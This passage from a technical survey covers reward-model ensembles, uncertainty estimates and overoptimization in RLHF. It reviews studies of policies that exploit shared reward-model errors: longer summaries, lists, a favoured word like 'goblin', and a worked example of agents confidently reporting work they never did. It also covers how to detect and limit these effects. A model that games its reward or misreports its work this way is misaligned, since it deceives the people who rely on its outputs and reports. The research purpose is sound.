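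In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, averaging the five models' scores improved on a single model but eventually led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Using the minimum score or the mean minus half the variance did not. The gains in final quality over a single model reached about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

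The result differs from the 2022 one partly because the tasks differ. Choosing informative comparisons requires disagreement to rank many ordinary pairs, while a cautious reward only has to reject a few extreme responses that one ensemble member overrates. Using a neural network as the true standard may also have helped. If that network scores long answers higher, long answers are better by definition, and five small models that also score them higher are not making an error. If human preferences were the standard, the same agreement could be a shared mistake.

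### Five pretrainings and five fine-tunings

To test the conjecture about pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and one of replies from a helpful assistant. For the third, the models learned to judge whether a news summary was factually consistent with its article.

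The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 percent on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). Their choices in best-of-n selection differed much more. Given the same 64 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 43 percent of the time if they shared the same pretraining and 26 percent of the time if they didn't, compared with 1.6 percent for random choice. This is an example of underspecification, in which models that do equally well on held-out data behave differently on other inputs.

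The models also gave different estimates of how much the selection improved the summaries. Best-of-64 raised the average score by 2.21 points on the model used for selection, 1.96 on models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 on models with different pretrainings. A developer who checked the selected summaries with another fine-tuning of the same base model would therefore confirm 89 percent of the apparent gain, compared with 76 percent using a model with a different pretraining. Agreement between reward models fell further during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretrainings.

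Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five, with the models in each ensemble coming either from the same pretraining run or from five different ones. For Reddit summarization, each ensemble selected the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 reward model judged that summary against a single one from the starting policy. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the selected summary won.

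| Rule | Same pretraining, 3B | Different pretrainings, 3B | Different pretrainings, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 72.1 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 73.1 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 71.5 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 72.7 |

Single models averaged 85.3 percent at 3 billion parameters and 68.5 percent at 220 million. At the larger size, the choice of pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule, and the plain mean did best. The cautious rules had a slight advantage at the smaller size.

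In reinforcement learning with the 770-million-parameter models and the weakest KL penalty, the judge gave the resulting summaries an average score of 1.43 when the reward came from a single model. Averaging the reward over five fine-tunings raised the score to 1.56, and averaging it over five pretrainings raised the score to 2.04.

The T5 judge had the same training data as the models it assessed, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation for the largest models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models. In best-of-n selection, the advantage of different pretrainings was significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. PaLM 2's evaluations also revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning lowered quality, so the T5 judge had probably missed some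 shared errors.

### Errors that all the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues examined the trained policies' outputs and found habits that even ensembles whose members had different pretraining had encouraged. In the assistant data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half were lists when the reward was the ensemble's mean, and the same happened with three of its five members used alone. On Reddit posts, training with the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but average lengths in the annotated data were not close to these. Training for factual consistency instead made the summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

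The models' preference for lists is the clearest sign of an implicit prior. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so their frequency does not explain the preference. The models may have learned it from something that lists resemble, such as thoroughness. Using five pretraining seeds did not prevent it, because all five models still had the same architecture, nearly the same kind of pretraining text and the same comparisons. Independently trained networks in the simplicity-bias experiments also all relied on the same feature.

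Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Earlier work found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the data. For example, a summary twice the usual length is far from the data, yet every model in the ensemble may score it by continuing the same trend.

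### How correlation affects error and disagreement

A short calculation shows how an ensemble can become less accurate while its members agree more. Suppose that five reward models have errors with mean zero and variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The error of their average has variance

(1/25)(5s² + 20rs²) = s²(r + (1 − r)/5)

To see what happens to disagreement, write each model's error as a shared part with variance rs² plus an individual part with variance (1 − r)s². The shared part moves all five scores together and cannot make them differ. The expected variance of the five scores around their average, with the usual divisor of 4, is therefore

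s²(1 − r)

The table gives both quantities for s² = 1.

| Correlation r | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The ensemble with more strongly correlated errors has more than twice the error variance and a quarter of the disagreement. A developer who chose the ensemble whose members agreed more would choose the worse one. Adding members helps little when r is high. With r = 0.8, expanding the ensemble to a hundred models would reduce the error variance only from 0.84 to 0.802, because averaging cannot remove the error that the models share.

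Subtracting the standard deviation has the same weakness. As r rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the average's typical error grows from √0.36 = 0.6 to 0.92, while the deduction shrinks from about √0.8 = 0.89 to 0.45 and no longer covers the error.

Disagreement is more useful for comparing inputs within one ensemble. If r is 0.2 everywhere but s² is four times as large for some responses, both the disagreement and the error variance are four times as large for those. This may be why Gleave and Irving found some correlation between disagreement and error. But the comparison can mislead when r changes from one input to another. For example, the models might make mostly individual errors on ordinary responses but mostly shared errors on long lists. A policy that learns to write lists would then move towards responses on which the models agree on the wrong score.

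### What the scores alone cannot identify

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, turn these observations into theorems about any group of reward models or judges. They write each evaluator's score as the response's true quality, plus a constant for the prompt, plus an error. If h is any function of the response with an average of zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores the same but changes the shared error.

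For instance, suppose five reward models all score lists one point higher than equally informative paragraphs. People may like lists that much more, or all five models may be wrong by one point. The scores would be the same in both cases, and so would every statistic computed from them, including disagreement. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or an assumption about the form of the errors.

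A second theorem limits the damage from best-of-n selection. Let v be the variance of the average score's error, and suppose that the errors are Gaussian or have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with that variance. When the ensemble selects the best of K responses, then on average

overstatement of the selected response ≤ b + √(2v ln K)

loss of quality compared with the best response ≤ 2√(2v ln K)

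Here b is the average of the evaluators' constants for the prompt. It affects the absolute score but not the choice between responses. With K = 64 and s² = 1, the square root is 1.73 for five models with r = 0.2 and 2.64 for five with r = 0.8. These are upper limits on the loss, which may be much smaller. The theorem also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, if the same limit on the errors holds at every step. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail when a policy trains on the scores, the case in which a developer would most want the guarantee.

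Their experiments measured how correlated the errors of real reward models are. For one set of four models (two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral), averaging reduced the error variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. This figure may be too low, because the experiments used a fifth reward model, built on Llama, as the measure of true quality, and any error in that model appears as an error shared by the other four. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, adding noise with variance 1 to the measure of true quality raised the estimate to 1.626.

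In theory, two stand-ins with independent noise solve this problem, because the covariance between the errors measured against one and those measured against the other does not contain the noise of either. Independence is hard to obtain in practice. Scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

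Math problems with known answers can be scored without a stand-in. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems. Using the minimum, an uncertainty penalty or a weighting by error covariance gave 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem. Compared with the average single model, the ensemble raised accuracy by 2.8 points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8) and greatly reduced how much the selected answers' scores overstated their quality. The small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3 percent of the problems, so the experiment had little power to distinguish the combination rules.

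### Choosing training data by disagreement

Afrin and Shihab also revisited the question Gleave and Irving had raised. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds, choosing prompts either at random or because the evaluators disagreed about the responses. In both cases, the preference labels came from the evaluators' average. A separate judge then scored the trained models.

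Choosing by disagreement gave higher scores in all three pairs of training runs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95 percent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Afrin and Shihab call this a negative result at one point, but the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm, and they conclude elsewhere that the pilot settles neither question. The pilot adds little to the 2022 finding.

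The calculation with r suggests that labeling responses on which the models disagree can correct errors specific to individual models, but can correct a shared error only if the chosen pairs happen to include it. In this experiment, the labels came from the evaluators' average, so any bias they all shared would also have entered the labels.

The reverse approach drops cases with high disagreement instead of seeking them out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains policies on scores from several language-model judges that follow a written rubric. It proposes weighting each judge by its confidence and masking cases where the judges disagree. Masking can remove noisy rewards, but it keeps responses that every judge scores highly for the same bad reason.

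### Other estimates of uncertainty

Several methods try to estimate uncertainty with less compute than a full ensemble, or with a better grounding in Bayesian statistics. Each one varies part of the reward model and keeps the rest fixed, and the fixed part still acts as a prior.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads on a frozen base model | Small output networks | The base model's hidden states |
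| Several low-rank adapters | Small changes throughout the network | The pretrained starting point |
| Weight averaging | The fine-tuned copies that enter the average | The pretrained starting point |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which hidden units the model switches off at random | One set of trained weights |
| Bayesian low-rank adapter | The adapter's weights, under a Gaussian prior | The pretrained weights and the adapter's form |
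| Bayesian linear head | The head's weights, under a Gaussian prior | The base model's hidden states |
| Gaussian process | The whole scoring function | The kernel, which defines similarity |

Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned copies into one network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single reward model. If the copies stay close enough to their common starting point that the score is approximately linear in the weights, the merged network's score is about the mean of the copies' scores. Merging can therefore reduce errors specific to individual copies, but it keeps the errors they share and doesn't show how much the copies disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the work on weight averaging and on low-rank ensembles had varied only the fine-tuning.

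A Bayesian low-rank adapter starts from one trained adapter and estimates how far its weights could move without fitting the comparisons much worse. It usually does this with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The estimate accounts for the limited number of comparisons, but the approximation describes only weights near one solution, and the prior gives no probability to changes that the adapter cannot make.

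The Bayesian linear head applies the same idea to the final layer alone, where the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. Let z be a response's hidden state and give the head's weights a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a response's score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training pairs. H is large in directions where preferred and rejected responses often differed, so u is small there. In directions where no pair differed, u stays as large as the prior allows. Unlike the spread of an ordinary ensemble, this uncertainty is therefore distance-aware, meaning that it increases as inputs move away from the training data.

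The comparisons provide information only about score differences, so it is better to compute the uncertainty of a difference by replacing z with the difference between two hidden states. In the rescaled example, with many training pairs and λ = 1, this gives the unfamiliar pair a standard deviation of 1.9, the same as full Bayesian inference.

The result depends on how the base model represents the responses. Suppose it represents correctness on a scale ten times smaller, so that each training pair differs by (0.1, 3) instead of (1, 3). The unfamiliar pair now differs by (0.1, −3), which is almost the opposite of a training pair. The predicted score difference becomes −1.0, and the standard deviation falls from 1.9 to 0.2. The method now predicts with near certainty that people prefer the wrong, longer answer, even though the comparisons have not changed and still give no evidence on this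 point. If the base model barely represents a distinction, the Bayesian head treats it as unimportant.

A Gaussian process depends on its kernel in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on methods that explicitly represent how far inputs have moved from the annotated data. Such a method could flag a summary twice the usual length that five reward models all score highly, but only if the kernel treated long summaries as different from short ones. It would also flag an excellent answer in a new style.

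*RewardUQ* compared four of these methods on RewardBench, using base models with up to 32 billion parameters and three sets of comparisons. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but an ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The size and starting point of the base model mattered more than the method. Methods that froze the base model did much better when it was already a reward model, trained on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general language model.

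Starting from a strong reward model makes sense if its training covered the kind of response the developer wants to score. But every member of the ensemble then inherits the shortcuts that model learned from those 26 million pairs, and the new comparisons may do little to remove them. RewardBench's fixed responses would not reveal these shared shortcuts. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates by themselves, so its ranking of methods may not hold for responses that a policy has optimized.

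### Reading an ensemble's scores for agents

For a chat-trained reward model that will score agents, a small ensemble might use two base models from different families, with two fine-tuning seeds for each. After centering the scores, the developer can compare their variation between seeds with their variation between base models. If the scores vary far more between base models, an ensemble built on only one of the base models would have given too narrow a spread.

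With a few hundred labelled pairs of trajectories, one can then check whether the models make the same errors. Suppose each of the four models ranks 40 percent of 300 pairs incorrectly. If the errors were independent, all four would be wrong on about 0.4⁴ = 2.6 percent of the pairs, or 8 of them. If all four are wrong on 75, most of their errors are shared, and adding more models of the same kind will not help much. Some of the 75 may be labelling errors, which look like shared model errors, so a second annotator should judge those pairs without seeing the first label.

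New labels should go to two groups of high-scoring trajectories from the policy. The first is those on which the reward models disagree most, since the models' individual errors are likely to be largest there and labels can correct them. High-scoring trajectories with low disagreement also need checking, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors the models share, and training will make the policy produce more of whatever these trajectories have in common.

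## Estimating what optimization will do to the errors

A reward model's ranking accuracy on labelled trajectories weights every pair equally, whereas best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the responses that score highest. Some responses score highly because annotators preferred similar ones, and others because of the implicit prior, even though nobody compared anything like them. Overrated responses barely affect accuracy if they are rare in the labelled data, but an optimized policy may produce them almost every time.

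### Low average error and a poor policy

Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's trajectories ends with a confident report of work the agent never did, and the comparisons contain none of these trajectories. The reward model scores them at 6, but people would rate them at −3. For simplicity, assume every other trajectory has a score and a true quality of 0. A random pair of trajectories includes a false report about 0.2 percent of the time, so a test on 1,000 pairs would contain about two of these errors.

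The table applies the solution of the KL-penalized objective, π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), at three strengths of the penalty.

| β | Share of false reports | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.4 | 1.7 | −0.86 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 6.8 | 6.0 | −3.0 |

More generally, if a kind of response has frequency p and scores h points above the rest, optimization multiplies its odds by exp(h/β), so it becomes the majority once h exceeds about β · ln(1/p). Rarity therefore gives only weak protection, since a kind of response that is a hundred times rarer needs about 4.6β more points to become the majority.

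This also shows that no level of average error on the starting policy's responses is low enough to guarantee a good result. If h = 2β · ln(1/p), the optimized odds of an overrated response are about 1/p. As p approaches zero, the probability of an overrated response therefore approaches one, while the average overstatement, p · h, approaches zero. With β = 1 and p equal to one in a million, h is 27.6 and the average overstatement is 0.00003.

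The argument holds only if some rare response is bad, the reward model can score it that highly, and optimization finds it. Each of these conditions can fail. A normalized transformer's score is bounded. If no response can score more than B points above the ordinary ones, responses with a total frequency below exp(−B/β) cannot become the majority. Reinforcement learning also has to sample a response before reinforcing it, so it will probably miss one that appears once in a billion attempts, unless similar but more common responses also score well and lead the policy there.

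*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a related result that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 for linear rewards. The usual estimate of the reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, but a policy trained on that estimate can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic estimate, which gives lower scores to responses with little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

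In practice, a more accurate judge can also train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with several checkpoints of a creative-writing judge. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of story pairs rose from 79.2 percent at step 250 to 82.3 percent at step 300, but the step-250 judge trained the better policy. Landesberg (2026), cited by Afrin and Shihab, found a related problem on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated its value for choosing among four answers to one prompt, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts.

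### Random error and unfamiliar responses

Optimization can exploit a reward model's errors in two ways. One is to select responses whose scores happen to be too high. If true quality and error are independent and Gaussian, then a response that scores s points above average has an expected quality above average of

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. When both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 64 responses scores about 3.3 points above average and is about 1.7 points better. Selecting from more responses still raises quality, but by less than the score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

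Quality can fall as the score rises only if the relation between them changes, which can happen when the policy moves into a region that the comparisons do not cover. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher, because longer answers are always better in its training data. Past some length, extra words stop helping, but the score keeps rising. They call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to explain most of the decline in their experiments.

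Ensembles therefore help more with random error than with mistaken extrapolation, which their members often share.

### Curves from a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human annotators would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They held out a tenth of the pairs and trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each small model and measured the policy's quality with the gold model.

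They expressed the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With R set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The square root is a natural unit because shifting a Gaussian distribution of scores upward by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so the average score rises in proportion to d. In both curves, a mainly describes the initial improvement and b describes how quickly further optimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

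As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4 for best-of-n, where KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.362 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.543 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.512 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.063 |

The true score peaks at a²/(4b), about 0.63, where d = a/(2b). The peak is fairly flat. Best-of-4 already gives 87 percent of the maximum gain, which is more than best-of-64 gives with 16 times as many draws. With 1,024 draws, almost all of the improvement is gone, even though the selected response has a higher reward-model score than with fewer draws.

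In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), which makes it hard to locate in advance. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. The same change in the best-of-n formula moves the peak from 12 draws to about 43. (Using the same coefficients for both methods is only for illustration, since Gao and colleagues fitted them separately.)

### What changes the coefficients

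With 90,000 training comparisons, larger reward models had smaller values of b under both methods. The coefficients changed roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every model size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by delaying and softening the decline. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as greater robustness.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the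 amount of data.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These results measure how far the small reward models depart from the gold model, which is also a neural network. The models share an architecture, so they may extrapolate alike where people would disagree with them. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

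### Newer tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly along simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

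Aouad and colleagues studied how the amount of data changes the curve, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold score each reward model could reach with best-of-n, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

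A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0 percent, so the data for this model don't determine the exact formula. Returns clearly diminish with either formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent. The pattern persisted when noisy choices replaced the gold model's fixed ones, which changed a third of the labels.

Their theory explains why data and optimization limit each other. Suppose that responses have independent Gaussian qualities with standard deviation s, and that each response is relevant to a prompt with probability q. For any policy that learns from M comparisons and moves at most K nats from its starting point, the average gain in quality is at most

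s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2qM)))

The first limit comes from the KL divergence needed to shift a Gaussian. The second comes from the number of responses in the comparisons, which is at most 2M. Under independence, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses. The result suggests letting the KL budget grow with ln M. For best-of-n, KL is about ln n − 1, so doubling the comparisons justifies roughly doubling n. The formula does not give the starting value, and the published fits concern the height of the peak rather than its position.

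Reward models are trained to generalize to new responses, which the independence assumption rules out. The proof is still informative about extrapolation because it uses an ideal score, the expected quality of a response given the comparisons. If that expectation comes from the correct prior, any policy chosen from the data has an average quality equal to its average score, so optimization cannot open a gap between them. A response that nobody has evidence about gets an average score. In this sense, when scores exceed quality, the reward model's implicit prior has led to higher scores for some responses than the evidence and a correct prior would justify.

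Raychev and colleagues trained policies rather than selecting from a fixed set of responses, and used their Reddit-trained judge as the gold evaluator. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training when the judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of the run. This is consistent with the finding on policy size by Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than at equal numbers of steps.

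Raychev and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not test, that a fine-tuned judge increasingly shares its base model's preferences as a policy's outputs become less like the training stories. If so, the base model's contribution to the score would grow during optimization. This experiment would also be harder to interpret, because the gold evaluator and the smaller judges all started from models in the same family.

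### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose a response's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting policy, which is a heavy tail, and a new policy raises this probability to 10/t for one chosen value of t. If t is 1,000, one response in 100 now scores above 1,000. This raises the average score by about 15 points, and the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. If t is 1,000,000, one response in 100,000 scores above 1,000,000. The average score still rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.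 With a light tail, such as a probability of exp(−t), the same change produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats for either value of t.

When scores have a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high average scores at a KL divergence close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, such a small change in the policy can hardly improve it, so almost all of the increase in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem proves only that these policies exist, and training may not find them.

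They also prove that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This result requires independence. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from average. For the rest, it adds Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the responses with added error, so optimization cannot raise quality more than one standard deviation above average, even though the errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality.

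Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model, but on random token sequences it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. The smaller model's scores on random token sequences were approximately normal. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, but the ones they found were so improbable that using the best one 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

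This is moderate evidence for light tails. The tests measured scores rather than errors, covered two models and searched a tiny part of the possible inputs. Architecture is another reason to expect no extreme tail. A normalized transformer's score is bounded, so it cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though it can still behave that way over the range that a policy reaches.

Light tails do not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. For a reward model trained on chat, the direction of extrapolation is therefore a more pressing concern than the largest possible score. A moderate but consistent preference for unnecessary tool calls would be enough to lower quality.

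### Goblins and gremlins

Even a small mistaken preference can spread, as one did in ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. A later investigation traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

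OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the data sets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI suggests that later training spread the use of these words, because rewarded outputs can end up among the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5.

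OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

OpenAI's account does not establish that a learned reward model was responsible. It refers throughout to a "reward signal", which could have come from a network trained on comparisons, a language model following written instructions, or both. OpenAI also identifies which signal favoured the words but does not explain why. Annotators may have liked creature metaphors, or a base model may have associated fantasy creatures with being nerdy. The personality's prompt asked for playful language, and a language model judging outputs against a similar description could have favoured the same words without any training examples of goblins.

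A developer with access to the scorer could narrow this down by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in otherwise identical responses and comparing the scores. Repeating the test on reward models trained from different base models, and on those base models used as judges, would show whether the preference existed before training on the preference comparisons. But the developer would have to know to test that word. OpenAI included it in its first check only because a safety researcher had happened to notice it.

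### What to track during optimization

The reward model's score is necessary for monitoring but is not very informative by itself, because it normally keeps rising after true reward peaks. The following measurements help to interpret it.

| Measurement | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons of current and earlier policies | The score rises but people no longer prefer the newer policy |
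| Score from a reward model with different pretraining | It stops rising while the training score continues |
| Length, lists, tool calls and repeated phrases | They move outside the range in the comparisons |
| Word frequencies against the starting policy | A word or phrase becomes much more common |
| Agreement between the reward model and its base model used as a judge | Agreement increases as the outputs become less familiar |

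The last measurement adapts the test that Raychev and colleagues propose for their hypothesis. Rising agreement would be a sign that the base model increasingly determines the score, though this can also happen because both are right.

Repeated phrases are worth checking for even when quality appears to be improving. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 percent of the stories the policy wrote at its peak rating began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time may never penalize this repetition.

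Human comparisons should cover many prompts, because results on a single prompt are erratic. Gao and colleagues asked one small policy what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, while the best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. With 400 comparisons on different prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a clear preference between two checkpoints but not a slight one.

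The fitted curves can help plan these checks but cannot replace them. Dividing R by d gives a straight line in d for best-of-n and in ln d for reinforcement learning, so two or more early measurements give estimates of a and b. Suppose people's judgments, converted to a score, give a gain of 0.40 at d = 0.5 and 0.60 at d = 1. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, which give a = 1, b = 0.4 and a best-of-n peak at 12 draws. If the second measurement had been 0.65, the predicted peak would be at about 32 draws. If 0.60 were the correct value, using 32 draws would still give 93 percent of the best true score, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak.

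### When to stop and when to collect comparisons

A KL penalty may have much the same effect as early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping earlier would have. At the same divergence, it also raised the reward-model score without measurably raising the gold score, so a developer who watched only the reward-model score would have thought the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

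A strong penalty can also waste a good reward signal. Raychev and colleagues trained policies by DPO on fresh comparisons from a verdict-only judge and varied the penalty strength β. The gold rating reached about 378 at β = 0.1 and at least 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest setting they tried. The stronger penalties may have kept the policy from improving. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model needed a substantial penalty to prevent overoptimization, so a penalty strength that is safe in one project may not suit another.

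A KL limit set for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the initial policy for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when compared at the same reward-model score. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grew about evenly, so checks at regular step intervals would cover the curve well.

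A reasonable rule is to stop when people no longer prefer the new policy to the previous checkpoint, or when an unfamiliar feature has become common and nobody has judged whether it is an improvement. The developer can then return to the best earlier checkpoint if its weights were saved. Raychev and colleagues evaluated policies every 10 steps but, according to the training script they kept, saved weights only every 50, so a policy that peaked at step 320 could be recovered only as it was at step 300 or 350. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by random error, so the chosen checkpoint needs a final evaluation on new prompts.

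To continue beyond that point, the developer needs comparisons of the current policy's own responses. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same after each retraining and that the distances d add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then raises the final score by

b · d · ln k

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4, one round gives a score of 1.8, two rounds give 2.9 and four give 4.0. The second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. However, it relies on this same analysis, which Gao and colleagues derived from their formula and did not test over several rounds.

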